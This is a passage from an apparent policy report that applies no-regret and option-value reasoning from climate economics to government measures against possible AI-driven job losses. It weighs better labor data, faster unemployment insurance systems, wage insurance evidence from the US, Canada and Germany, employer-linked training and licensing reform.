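A government can begin sorting measures long before such a study is finished. It mainly needs estimates of what each measure would cost if AI had little effect on jobs and what the measure would save if the effect were large. A few measures may be worth taking in either case. For the rest, the choice depends on how likely a shock is and how hard it would be to start the measure late or to stop it.

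### Why few measures are no-regret

A no-regret measure does no harm in any future. If *L*(*a*, *s*) is the loss with measure *a* in future *s*, and *L*(0, *s*) is the loss without it, the test is

$$L(a,s) \le L(0,s) \quad \text{for every future } s$$

The name "no-regret" is a little misleading, because the test compares a measure with doing nothing, while regret is the shortfall from the best available policy. A clearer application form that saves $1 billion in every future passes the test, but a government that did nothing else would have enormous regret if the shock to jobs lasted.

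Most measures fail the no-regret test in the mild future, where few people lose work and the government pays for protection that few people need. Such a measure passes only if its other benefits cover its cost. In the loss table, Prepare fails narrowly because it loses 20 in the mild future, while Wait loses nothing. Prepare is a low-regret measure, meaning that it loses a little in some futures and avoids much larger losses in others.

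The terms "no-regret" and "low-regret" come from climate policy. Climate-ADAPT's *Prioritising adaptation options and selecting preferred ones* defines no-regret options as those worthwhile however much the climate changes. One example in ClimateXChange's *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation actions* is repairing leaky water pipes, which saves water in any climate and helps in a drought. The equivalent for jobs might be a benefits computer system that saves more in staff time and wrong payments than it costs, even if claims never rise.

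In *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008), the economist Stéphane Hallegatte described no-regret measures as one of five ways to plan for an uncertain climate. Most of the climate examples below come from his 2010 slides. The equivalents for jobs are illustrations.

| Method | Climate example | Possible equivalent for jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret measures | Better building standards | A benefits system that saves money in normal times |
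| Reversible choices | Stricter limits on where people may build | Extra benefits with an expiry date |
| Cheap safety margins | Drainage in Copenhagen | A claims system with room for more applications than any past recession brought |
| Soft measures | Long-term planning instead of construction | Agreements to share staff between agencies instead of new offices |
| Shorter time horizons | Shorter-lived housing where hurricanes are common | Short courses for current vacancies instead of ten-year training plans |

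A limit on building in a flood plain is reversible because a town can lift it later, while houses already built there are hard to remove. Reversible choices and safety margins can both lose money if the mild future occurs. Hallegatte's list is useful for AI and jobs because it gives planners other measures to use after they run out of those that pass the strict test.

### The opportunity-cost objection

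A measure that is no-regret compared with doing nothing may still be worse than another use of the same money. Suppose a new claims system costs $100 million and saves $130 million in every future. If spending the same $100 million on help with job searches would save $150 million in every future, choosing the claims system would leave the country $20 million worse off than it could have been, and officials would regret the choice however AI affected jobs.

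The best reply is to subtract the value of the best other use of a measure's money, staff and legislative time from its benefits before applying the test. ClimateXChange's definition does this in part by excluding measures that involve hard trade-offs with other policy goals. Making the full subtraction keeps the concept sound but makes the test harder to pass, and the claims system above would fail it. The objection matters less when a government can afford both measures, or when a measure, such as adding a question to an existing survey, costs almost nothing.

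Even a measure that pays for itself can go unadopted. PANORAMA's *Selection of no-regret adaptation measures* lists the usual obstacles for climate projects, including lack of finance, lack of information and legal constraints. Any of these could delay a benefits system too. The agency that would buy the computers may also have little reason to do so if another agency saves the money.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

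In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether a government should develop a piece of wild land now or leave the decision until later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in its simplest form. Development is irreversible, and the government will learn next period what the land is worth developed (*D*) and preserved (*P*). If it preserves the land now, it can pick the better use once it knows. If it commits in advance, it can only pick the use with the better average. The gain from choosing later is the option value:

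$$E[\max(P,D)] - \max(E[P],E[D]) \ge 0$$

Suppose preservation is worth 40 for certain, while development is worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. Development has the higher average value, 50. A government that waits to learn which value is correct gets 100 half the time and 40 the other half, an average of 70. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 20, even to a government that doesn't mind risk.

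Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for business investment. In an example from *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990), a firm can build a factory for $800 that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Building now is worth $1,100 − $800 = $300 on average, so the firm would build under the usual rule. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the opportunity is worth $386 in today's money, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86.

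Even in this example, the firm should build at once if the chance of a price rise is above 88 percent or if the factory costs less than $642, because the revenue lost by waiting would then outweigh the value of what it could learn. Pindyck adds that irreversibility matters less when delay is costly or when there is little time to delay.

Fisher shows that the wilderness and factory models are formally equivalent, and that waiting has option value in them only because the decision maker learns something by waiting. The OECD likewise lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as conditions for option value. A government that spent next year watching employment figures might learn little, since the 2030 scenarios barely differ until after 2027.

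A government can also buy an option. Devpolicy's *Getting real about adaptation to climate change* describes a town that may need a sea wall. The town can prepare the land now and build the wall only when the sea has clearly risen. If the sea does not rise, the town can sell the land or use it for something else. Standby laws and a faster payment system would similarly leave open the decision on a large income program and shorten its lead time, the time between the decision to use the program and the moment it helps people.

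### Programs and careers are both hard to restore

Uncertainty can favor early action as well as delay, as Pindyck (1998) explains in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. A government that forces power stations to install pollution filters cannot get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But some pollution damage is permanent, which is a reason to act early. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not account for either effect.

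Sunk costs alone can greatly raise the level of damage at which a government should act. In Pindyck's basic model, a government can end emissions by paying a one-off cost, while the damage from each unit of pollution varies randomly over time. It should act only when that damage reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the level at which benefits would ordinarily equal costs, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4 percent, no upward trend in damage and annual volatility of 20 percent, γ is 2, so the damage must be twice that level. At 30 percent volatility, it must be about 2.8 times that level.

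When both irreversibilities are present, theory alone cannot determine which is larger. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, observes that economic irreversibility, in which he includes political inflexibility, is often the larger one in environmental problems.

Jobs policy has the same two problems. A permanent income program is hard to undo because people plan their lives around it and will fight to keep it. But delay can also do lasting harm. Someone who spends three years out of an occupation may lose skills, contacts and a home, and a benefit that arrives in the fourth year will help pay the bills but will not restore the career.

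A government cannot determine from the environmental results which of these losses is larger, but it can reduce both. An expiry date reduces what the government loses if it acts and AI changes little, and a short lead time reduces what workers lose if the government waits and AI changes a lot.

### Break-even odds

The loss table makes it possible to say how likely a shock has to be before preparing is worthwhile. Suppose first that the only alternative to the mild future is the sharp but temporary shock, with probability *p*. Preparing costs 20 more than waiting in the mild future and saves 180 in the shock. It is the better choice when

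$$180p > 20(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{20}{200} = 10\%$$

If the lasting shock is the only one possible, preparing saves 400 when it occurs, and the threshold probability is 20/420, or about 4.8 percent. If both shocks are possible, preparing is better when 200 times the chance of the temporary shock plus 420 times the chance of the lasting one exceeds 20. A 5 percent chance of the temporary shock and a 3 percent chance of the lasting one would be enough.

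Each break-even probability is the cost of preparing divided by what being ready saves in that shock. The government pays 20 for preparation in every future, and being ready saves 200 in one shock and 420 in the other, before subtracting that payment. The break-even probability rises if preparation costs more and falls if being ready saves more.

| Assumption | Break-even odds, temporary shock | Break-even odds, lasting shock |
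|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10% | 4.8% |
| Preparing costs 60 instead of 20 | 30% | 14.3% |
| Preparing costs 20 but saves 15 in ordinary administration | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Preparation takes so long that readiness saves only half as much | 20% | 9.5% |
| An unprepared government takes longer to respond, which adds 100 to the loss from waiting | 6.7% | 3.8% |

If the administrative savings reached 20, the break-even odds would fall to zero and preparing would be a no-regret measure. A no-regret measure is therefore a low-regret measure whose break-even odds are zero, and a government can lower a measure's break-even odds by finding everyday uses for it.

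Longer lead times can make preparing for a shock more or less valuable. Preparation that takes years may do little good because the shock may arrive first, but preparing becomes more valuable if an unprepared government would take years to respond. In related research on investment, Maoz (2008) finds in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* that uncertainty discourages investment when projects take little time to build, but that some increases in uncertainty encourage it when the delays are long enough. This can happen because a firm that waits for good news before starting a slow project may miss the good years.

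Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14 percent. If rapid progress brought a job shock half the time, the chance of such a shock would be 7 percent. That would be high enough to justify preparing for a lasting shock but not for a temporary one, so the main question to debate is how long the losses would last.

If the possible futures are the mild one and the lasting shock, Prepare is the best of the three policies when the probability of the lasting shock is between 4.8 and 56 percent. Above 56 percent, the full program does better than Prepare.

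That wide range depends on the full program being hard to stop. Suppose the government could cancel it after a year if AI changed little, and lose 40 instead of 400. The full program would then beat preparing even if the odds of a severe shock were only about 6 percent. This is a strong argument for reversible programs, but it relies on the favorable assumptions that the government can tell within a year that the shock is mild and that legislators will be willing to end payments voters have started to receive.

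### Capital accounts and the case for starting early

Some proposals are hard to classify because their benefits depend on when they begin. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes capital accounts for every American. The federal government already seeds investment accounts for children at birth. Anthropic would extend them to all working-age adults, with early priority for young adults entering the workforce and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. It argues that the accounts must start before disruption is visible because their returns compound over time, but concedes that they would not cushion job losses in the near term.

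A deposit of $5,000 that grew at 5 percent a year would reach about $6,400 after five years and $13,300 after 20. This slow growth would not much help someone who loses a job in 2028. It also makes the deadline less strict than it sounds, because waiting a year to make the same deposit would lower the balance at year 20 by about 5 percent. The government could also use the money to reduce its debt during that year. If that saved 2 percent interest and the government added the saving to the deposit, the balance would be only about 3 percent lower.

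A better argument for starting early is that the accounts act as insurance. If AI makes capital more valuable and labor less so, shares could rise while wages fall, and people who owned no shares beforehand would miss the gain. The insurance works only to the extent that share prices do not already reflect AI's future effects.

In the mild future, deposits in capital accounts mostly move money from taxpayers to account holders. The loss to society is the cost of administration, the economic harm from higher taxes and whatever better use the money had. Capital accounts are not no-regret by the strict test, but small ones could be low-regret. Starting with small deposits also creates an option to add more later.

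### Emergency rules that nobody uses

A government could draft laws now for extending benefits in a crisis, test them, and never need them. The work would then have produced no benefit, so drafting is not strictly a no-regret measure, but it is about as good a low-regret measure as one could find.

Suppose drafting and testing the rules costs $10 million, and having them ready gets help to people three months sooner in a shock where each month of delay does $1 billion of harm. Preparing the rules breaks even if the probability of such a shock is 10/3,000, or one in 300. If the harm from delay were a tenth as large, the break-even probability would still be only about 3 percent. The rules can therefore be worth preparing even if they are never used.

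The more serious worry is that the rules will not save three months. Old rules may suit the last crisis better than the next one, so somebody has to keep updating them. Having a law ready also doesn't ensure that people get paid. Anthropic notes that many US states took months to put emergency extensions into effect during the pandemic, when old computer systems couldn't handle the number of claims. If the computers are the bottleneck, drafting a law without fixing them will save very little time.

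### Help that could backfire

The most awkward measures help in one kind of shock and do harm in another. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse by strengthening the link between income and employment, which society might then need to loosen. A tax credit for firms that keep their workers is a plausible example. It keeps people in jobs that will soon be useful again if the shock is temporary, but if the shock lasts, the government could spend years subsidizing jobs that will disappear and exclude people who have no employer.

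Such a measure is not no-regret, even if it is cheap. Suppose the credit saves 100 in a temporary shock and adds 150 to the loss in a lasting one. Leaving the mild future aside, the credit is worthwhile only if a shock, should one occur, has at least a 60 percent chance of being temporary. Early wage data will not settle which kind of shock has occurred, because both kinds look much the same at first.

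If the credit expired after two years and this reduced the harm in a lasting shock from 150 to 30, the required share would fall from 60 to 23 percent. This works only if the credit ends on schedule, and firms that receive it will ask for an extension when times are hardest.

Anthropic presents this harm as a possibility, and it is easy to exaggerate. Most adults already depend on wages, so two more years of a job credit might entrench that dependence very little. But the general danger is real in climate policy. A review of more than 150 pieces of literature by Lisa Dilling and colleagues found that policies sold as no-regret can unexpectedly increase vulnerability (described in CIRES, 2015). Planners had judged those policies worthwhile without considering climate change. Officials could make the same mistake with a job credit if they judged it only by past recessions.

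### The cost of uncertainty itself

Uncertainty about AI may do harm even if the feared job losses never come. The mild future described so far, in which AI does little harm and preparation brings little benefit, leaves out this possibility. Reyes (2026), in *Uncertainty*, measures this uncertainty with an index of newspaper articles that discuss AI, the economy and uncertainty together. To separate uncertainty from excitement about AI, Reyes removes the part of the index that moves with general news about AI and the economy, then keeps only the months with a dated event such as a major model release.

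After an unexpected rise of typical size in this uncertainty, US hourly wages fall by about 0.1 percent and stay lower. Hours worked fall by nearly 0.2 percent and recover after around ten months. Share prices drop by about 0.3 percent, while employment barely changes. For someone earning $60,000, the lower hourly wage amounts to a loss of about $60 a year. That loss is small, but it would affect a great many people who had not lost a job to AI.

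Announced rules might reduce this cost. *Wait-and-see* (Stokey, 2016) models firms that stop investing while they wait to learn about a tax change and resume once the uncertainty ends. Pindyck argues that stable and credible policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives do. A government that said in advance when benefits would rise and who would pay for them could spare firms and families some guesswork.

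Reyes's results give reasons to expect only a modest effect. He thinks AI uncertainty works mainly through wage bargaining, where the threat of automation weakens workers before any machine replaces them, rather than through firms postponing investment, as in Stokey's model. A vote or ruling can settle uncertainty about policy, but each advance in AI tends to raise new questions. Policy announcements can also add to the uncertainty. The index rose around the US executive order on AI in October 2023, much as it did around the release of GPT-4.

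A guarantee of benefits could still help in wage bargaining, since workers with something to fall back on can refuse a pay cut more easily. Reyes does not test this. If it is true, preparation would help even in the mild future, and the break-even odds would fall. Until someone measures this effect, a government should leave it out of the calculation.

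## Which measures are worth adopting now

Think tanks, researchers and advocacy groups have published many lists of measures that they consider worth adopting however AI affects jobs. To check such a claim, it helps to ask what the measure costs if AI's effect is mild, what it saves if the effect is severe, how long it takes to put in place, and whether a government can reverse it.

Five measures are worth evaluating in full: better data on AI use and job changes, modern systems for paying unemployment insurance, wage insurance, training linked to employers, and easier entry into licensed occupations.

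### What the lists recommend

Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* describes two scenarios for 2030. Participants in the July 2026 workshop, which Partnership on AI organized with the Windfall Trust, worked backward from both. In the Slow scenario, AI keeps improving, but at a slowing pace, and mainly affects knowledge work. Underemployment, contract work and unstable incomes spread, but the unemployment rate stays too low to prompt a response. In the Fast scenario, AI improves faster than it does today and robots advance too. Jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and asset owners receive most of the gains.

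Participants revised a starter list of proposals in small groups and then voted. In the discussions about the United States, more support went to these ideas:

- taxes on AI-generated wealth
- wider collective bargaining
- more generous UI that covers more people
- a large expansion of training through community colleges and apprenticeships
- universal services that do not depend on having a job, built by expanding programs such as Medicare and Social Security

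The organizers were looking for "no-regrets" actions, but even in their Slow scenario, many people lose hours and steady income. A measure could therefore do well in both the Slow and Fast scenarios and still waste a great deal of money if AI changes little. Expanding Medicare to everyone is an example, and it would also be very hard to undo. Many participants worried instead that the proposals were too small for the Fast scenario.

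Tawil's paper for Carnegie makes two recommendations that people who are alarmed, patient or excited about AI could all accept. The first is to improve data, and the second is to design and pilot wage insurance and training for professions likely to lose jobs. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* also starts with data, then calls for "rapid-response frameworks" and work on an automation assistance program that could grow with need.

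Other groups concentrate on benefits. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from October 2026, proposes larger and longer unemployment insurance (UI) payments and standard eligibility rules. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from November, argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers today. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* calls for a national UI baseline, better job centers and federal wage insurance.

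The economist Robert Litan estimates the cost of a new form of protection in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by Brookings in October. He has argued for wage insurance since the 1980s.

| Measure | Who recommends it |
|---|---|
| Better data | Tawil; GovAI; Economic Policy Institute, for helping people search for work; the workshop's global group |
| Stronger UI | Economic Policy Institute; Third Way; Equitable Growth; the workshop's US group |
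| Wage insurance | Tawil, as a pilot; Third Way |
| Training | Tawil, as a pilot; the workshop's US group |

The lists overlap most on UI and data, though "stronger UI" can mean a faster computer system or a larger check, and the four questions have very different answers for each. The lists differ on whether workers affected by AI should have their own program. The Economic Policy Institute warns that eligibility for a separate program would be hard to define and that Congress might not renew it. GovAI is more open to the idea.

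A recommendation can also qualify as "no-regret" because it commits people to very little. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) gives businesses a list of "no-regret" strategies that begins with "Start small, build fast, scale what works". That advice seems sound in any plausible future, but it is probably too general to settle a decision.

### Better data on AI use and job moves

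The US government tracks AI adoption mainly through a Census Bureau survey of businesses. Tawil points out that firms answer only yes or no when asked whether they use AI, so a company that has automated a whole department gives the same answer as one where a manager drafts emails with a chatbot.

Layoff announcements are not much clearer. Partnership on AI reports that employers blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts from January to June 2026, nearly double the total for all of 2025. Nobody knows how many of those firms were actually cutting jobs because they had hired too many people during the pandemic.

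The records of job moves are better. Census files built from employers' unemployment insurance filings track workers from one employer to the next, along with their quarterly pay. They could show whether displaced office workers found new jobs and how much less they earned. But researchers' access is incomplete. The main US study of wage insurance, published in 2024, was limited to full records from 24 states and the District of Columbia, and its earnings data ended in 2014.

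The illustrative loss table gives a rough idea of what better information could be worth. If the chances of a mild, temporary and lasting shock are 90, 7 and 3 percent, Prepare is the best single choice, with an expected loss of $41.4 billion. A government that knew in advance which shock was coming could choose Wait, Prepare or the full program accordingly, which would cut the expected loss to $14.4 billion. Perfect information would therefore be worth $27 billion. No survey comes close to perfect, but one that provided even 1 percent of that benefit would be worth $270 million.

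The survey helps a government respond to AI only if the findings could change its policies. The data would also have everyday uses, such as showing colleges which courses lead to jobs, so the survey would probably be worth its cost even in the mild future.

Data collection has to start early because some information cannot be recovered later. If the Census Bureau adds a question in 2029, it cannot use the answers to reliably establish how firms used AI in 2027. By contrast, the bureau can easily drop a question that proves useless.

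The more ambitious proposals have bigger drawbacks. Tawil favors exploring partnerships between the Labor Department, AI developers and payroll companies to publish detailed figures on how businesses use AI. Firms would worry about trade secrets and workers about privacy, and AI developers have an interest in how the figures look. Adding survey questions and speeding up access to existing records would avoid most of these problems.

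### Paying unemployment benefits faster

The old computer systems that delayed emergency benefits during the pandemic also limited what Congress could offer. In 2020 it added the same $600 a week to everyone's benefit, partly because many states could not quickly calculate a supplement based on each person's past pay, so many low-paid workers received more than they had earned. States also paid large sums to people who did not qualify, including organized fraudsters.

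A modern system should make payments faster and more accurate, though the two goals sometimes conflict. Extra identity checks, for example, stop some fraud but delay some honest claims.

Families eventually receive a late payment, so the harm from delay is what happens while they wait, such as missed rent or expensive loans. Suppose a new system would get money to 500,000 people in one state six weeks sooner in a severe shock, and each week of waiting does $50 of harm per person. The system would then prevent $150 million of harm in such a shock. If it costs $60 million and saves $50 million in staff time and wrong payments over its life, its net cost is $10 million. The state should buy it if the chance of such a shock is above 10/150, or about 7 percent. If it saved $60 million in staff time and wrong payments, it would be no-regret, because it would cover its cost even without a shock.

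The strongest reason to begin now is that the work can take years. A state has to choose a supplier, transfer old records and test the system while continuing to pay current claims. Large government software projects often run late or over budget, and the state cannot recover the money if the project fails. Replacing the system one part at a time limits that loss.

Even a perfect payment system helps only people who are entitled to benefits and apply for them. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* finds that benefit claims in 2026 have not risen along with the unemployment rate. Unemployment insurance also depends on past wages, so it does little for graduates who have never been hired. If AI reduces employment mainly by stopping junior hiring, much of the harm will fall on people the insurance does not cover.

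Larger or longer UI benefits are a separate choice. Economists sometimes compare programs by the marginal value of public funds, which is the amount recipients would pay for a program divided by its net cost to the government. In the wage-insurance study's review of earlier work, most estimates for UI were between 0.4 and 1, meaning that recipients valued each dollar of net cost at 40 cents to a dollar. The measure leaves out how benefits support a weak economy by keeping people spending, which would matter most in a severe shock.

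On these figures, a permanent increase in UI benefits does not pay for itself in the mild future. People who think current benefits are too low may support it anyway, but their argument does not depend on AI.

### Wage insurance for workers displaced by trade

Wage insurance has stronger evidence behind it than most proposals for addressing AI's effects on jobs, but that evidence conflicts. The most favorable results come from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a US program that ran from 1962 to 2022 for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. TAA mainly offered training, with up to three years of unemployment insurance for workers who enrolled in it.

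A permanent version of wage insurance joined TAA in 2009 for workers aged 50 and older. It paid half of the gap between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 under the usual rules, and excluded people whose new job paid more than $50,000. If *w₀* is the old wage and *w* the new one, the worker received

$$w + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_0 - w)$$

A $40,000 job was therefore worth $45,000 a year to someone who used to earn $50,000. Economic theory predicts that workers will accept lower offers than before and will search harder because an offer is worth more to them.

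Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, tested this on 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms, using the age limit as a natural experiment. People who lose a job just after turning 50 are much like people who lose one just before, so a jump in employment at that age suggests that wage insurance had an effect. But disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, and some people stop working as a result. To account for this, they subtracted the change in employment at 50 among workers at firms that the Labor Department had refused TAA.

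Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the difference disappeared after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more than they otherwise would have, not counting the insurance payments. Workers just too young to qualify earned $68,630 on average over the same period.

Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. Eligible workers' first spell without a job was about three months shorter, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly three weeks to five months. They were no more likely to find a job eventually, and they did not move into growing industries more often, which supporters of the policy had hoped they would.

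Their new jobs did not pay less either, even though the subsidy made low wages more acceptable. A likely reason is that job offers get worse the longer someone is out of work. Workers who returned quickly avoided some of that decline, which offset their willingness to settle for less.

### Did it really pay for itself?

Hyman and colleagues estimate that the government gained $10,818 per eligible worker from extra taxes and lower UI payments. They put the likely cost at about $3,120 ($2,970 in wage insurance and $149 in administration), so on these figures the program more than paid for itself.

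Slightly over half of the savings came from lower UI payments, and TAA offered UI for an unusually long time. Regular UI usually ends after 26 weeks, so getting a worker back to work in month 15 instead of month 18 would save no benefits, but it would still raise income tax revenue. At the study's 19.3 percent rate, the tax on an extra $18,000 of earnings is about $3,500, which would roughly cover the program's cost by itself.

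The comparison group raises a harder problem. Workers under 50 could get TAA's long benefits only if they trained, and people in full-time courses are often not working. Some of the early employment gap may therefore come from younger workers being in class. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, fits this explanation. It found that wage insurance raised employment in the short run but may have effects similar to those of TAA training in the long run.

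Hyman and colleagues tested part of this concern with a simulation. When they cut unemployment insurance from ten quarters to two, the effect of wage insurance on time out of work shrank by at most 6.7 percent. But in the same model, wage insurance reduced time out of work by only about half a quarter, compared with a full quarter in the data. The difference is within the margin of error, but the true effect could be smaller than the reported figure.

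A national program might also work differently because of its size. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new UI claims were eligible under TAA, and employers did not know who they were. If half the workforce had wage insurance, some employers could offer lower wages and let the government make up part of the difference. When vacancies are scarce, a subsidized worker who finds a job sooner may take one that somebody else would have gotten.

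### Weaker results in Canada and Germany

Canada tested a more generous subsidy in the mid-1990s and got much less from it. *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer 2010) describes a randomized experiment with 8,144 displaced workers in five places. The project offered to replace 75 percent of lost earnings, up to $250 a week, for half of the workers if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Payments could last until two years after the offer.

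The offer raised full-time employment during the search period by only 4.4 percentage points. After 15 months, average earnings were 4.6 percent lower than in the control group, which suggests that some people had accepted worse jobs. Time on unemployment benefits barely changed.

The government spent C$1,340 more per person in the group that received the offer, while the average person in that group gained C$569. The C$771 difference is roughly what the group lost in earnings per person. If wage insurance always worked this way, it would fail the no-regret test because part of the money would pay for people to earn less than they could have, but it would pass if it worked as TAA did.

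Germany's program lasted from 2003 to 2011 and paid workers aged 50 or older half of their net wage loss in the first year and 30 percent in the second. Someone whose gross monthly pay fell from €4,000 to €3,500 could receive €111 a month. Few people used it, with under 10,000 participants up to 2006 and almost 20,000 during 2011.

In *Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers*, van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan (2016) tested whether ignorance of the program was the problem by sending brochures to randomly chosen unemployed men who were eligible. The brochures raised awareness by about 20 percentage points. Among men aged 50 to 54, more took the subsidy but no more found work, so the additional subsidies went to men who would have taken those jobs anyway. Among men aged 55 to 59, the chance of finding a job rose by about 4 percentage points in the medium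 run. The brochures had no effect on men over 60.

These results measure the effect of telling people about an existing subsidy, so they cannot establish what would have happened without the subsidy. They do show how easily wage insurance can become a windfall.

The rules explain some of the gap between countries. Germany required people to apply before starting the new job. Canada required them to find full-time work within 26 weeks, which excluded six in ten, and only two in ten ever received a payment. Under TAA, more than 30 percent of eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks. They could still receive payments, although for less than two years.

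The Canadian experiment has the more reliable design because offers were assigned at random, but the program in the US study is closer to what a modern American program would look like. Neither study tested wage insurance on workers who lost jobs to AI, and the US study provides no direct evidence on people in their twenties and thirties. A government should expect wage insurance to get some people back to work sooner but should not count on it to save money.

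### How wage insurance would do in each future

Wage insurance costs little if few people lose their jobs, because the government pays only when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. At TAA's cost per eligible worker, the program would cost about $3.1 billion before any savings if a million workers were eligible, and about $310 million if 100,000 were. If AI displaces few workers, wage insurance is therefore much less risky than retraining centers or a permanent income payment, whose costs do not fall when workers turn out not to need them.

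The program pays only people who find a new job at lower pay, so in a severe shock it would not help those who can't find work. Most participants in Canada's program missed the deadline even though the economy was doing reasonably well. Hyman and colleagues found similar effects in US areas with high and low unemployment, which is encouraging, but a lasting fall in demand for labor could be far worse than anything in their data. Payments also stop after two years, while wages could stay low for much longer.

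*Resilient by Design* addresses this limit by pairing two programs. The first would offer workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, which suit a short-lived rise in unemployment. The second is an income guarantee, which would become the main emphasis if unemployment became widespread and persistent.

The program would need a new law, but it could start soon after one passed. State UI agencies already collect wage records from employers, so they know what a claimant used to earn and can check what the new job pays. Ending the program would also be fairly simple. Congress could close it to new applicants, and all existing recipients would leave within two years.

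The conflicting evidence is a good reason to run trials before a shock arrives. A trial that enrolled people during 2027 and followed them for two years would report around 2030, so a government that waits for severe job losses will have to design the program without knowing what works. Trials could include younger workers and vary the deadline and the size of the subsidy. Voyer suggests combining the offer with help searching for work, since people who held one job for many years may not know how to look for another.

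Even cheap trials can be hard to fund. In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*, former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo argues that elected officials have little incentive to take risks, and that philanthropy should help states pilot wage support and new apprenticeships.

Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, object that earlier programs of this kind did little for workers and raised costs for everyone else, and they fear that new safety nets could idle millions of people. The Canadian results support the first complaint. The worry about idleness applies less to wage insurance than to long unemployment benefits, because wage insurance pays people only after they return to work. Even in Canada, the offer slightly increased full-time employment during the first six months.

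### Training with a job at the end

Politicians have turned to training after most waves of job loss, often with disappointing results. *The Effectiveness of Training for Displaced Workers with Long Prior Job Tenure*, a survey of experiments and other research, calls the findings "not encouraging". Many workers who lose long-held jobs permanently lose a large part of their pay, and few courses raise earnings enough to make up for it.

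TAA's own training did better than most. Its marginal value of public funds was 2.7, according to earlier research that Hyman and colleagues cite, so it gave participants $2.70 of value for each dollar of net public cost. They also cite a large review finding that training and similar programs do less for older workers, who have fewer years left to use a new skill.

Tawil describes two further problems that AI could make worse. First, the benefits of one important US retraining program faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. Second, technical and health courses have tended to raise pay, unlike courses in sales, services and social science, but many technical jobs are among those most exposed to AI.

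The return on a training course depends heavily on how long the skill stays useful. Suppose a course costs $9,000, including the wages a student gives up, and raises pay by $3,000 a year. It breaks even after three years. The country loses $3,000 per student if AI takes over the skill after two years, and gains $6,000 if the skill lasts five.

Linking training to employers can reduce this risk, because a firm with a vacancy knows more than a planner about which skills it needs this year. Randomized trials give this approach some support. WorkAdvance prepared people in New York, Ohio and Oklahoma for jobs in particular local industries. It raised earnings, but results varied widely between providers. Evaluations of general federal training under the earlier Job Training Partnership Act and Workforce Investment Act found smaller gains and, for some groups, none.

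Good training providers are scarce, and a government cannot create hundreds of them in a year. It could expand proven ones now, withhold part of their funding until graduates have held a job for some months, and ask employers to interview or hire a set number of graduates. Employers might otherwise take subsidies for training they would have provided anyway.

Publicity alone will not fill courses. Van den Berg also worked on a German experiment that mailed 10,000 brochures about subsidized training to workers who might be eligible. The brochures more than doubled awareness of the subsidy but did not increase its use.

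The workshop participants disagreed about when training would help. The US group generally favored it in both the Slow and Fast scenarios. People in the global group more often thought it suited the Slow scenario and preferred public investment and social protection in the Fast one. The second view is more convincing because training prepares people for jobs but doesn't create them, so if two people apply for every job, training one of them mostly changes who gets it.

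Short courses for existing vacancies are still a reasonable low-regret measure. They can start within months where a good provider exists, and a government can stop funding them at the end of a year. A very large general retraining program is a gamble because the government would spend most of the money before anyone knew which skills AI would leave valuable, and students could not get their time back.

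### Easier entry to licensed work

About a fifth of US workers need a government license to do their job, including nurses, electricians and barbers. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* proposes loosening these requirements, though most of the other lists of proposals leave this out.

Licensed occupations could be good options for displaced workers. Many involve physical or personal work, and Tawil notes that licensing rules in medicine, law and finance restrict what AI may legally do without a person. But licensing rules can also keep displaced workers out. If a license requires 1,500 hours of classes, a student attending 30 hours a week needs 50 weeks to finish, almost twice the usual length of unemployment insurance. Cutting the requirement to 600 hours would shorten the training to 20 weeks.

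Licensing reform costs the government very little, but customers may get worse or more dangerous service if the dropped requirements were useful. That risk is small when one state accepts an experienced electrician's license from another state with similar standards, and much larger when a state shortens the training of people who give anesthetics. Current license holders also lose some protection from competition, and they will lobby hard against the change.

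Sensible reforms help people move between states and change careers even if AI's effect is mild. If it is severe, they help people enter some of the remaining jobs, but they cannot add many new ones. If many displaced office workers moved into a few trades at once, pay there would fall, much as it does in Korinek and Suh's model when automation crowds people into fewer tasks.

A state can pass such a law in one legislative session, and people who already hold licenses can benefit almost at once, though new entrants still need time to train. The state can later reverse the law for future applicants, but it is unlikely to stop people who have already qualified from working.

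### Sorting the measures

The table applies the four questions to each measure. A measure is rated no-regret only if its everyday benefits cover its cost, so officials should check that they do in their own state before relying on the rating.

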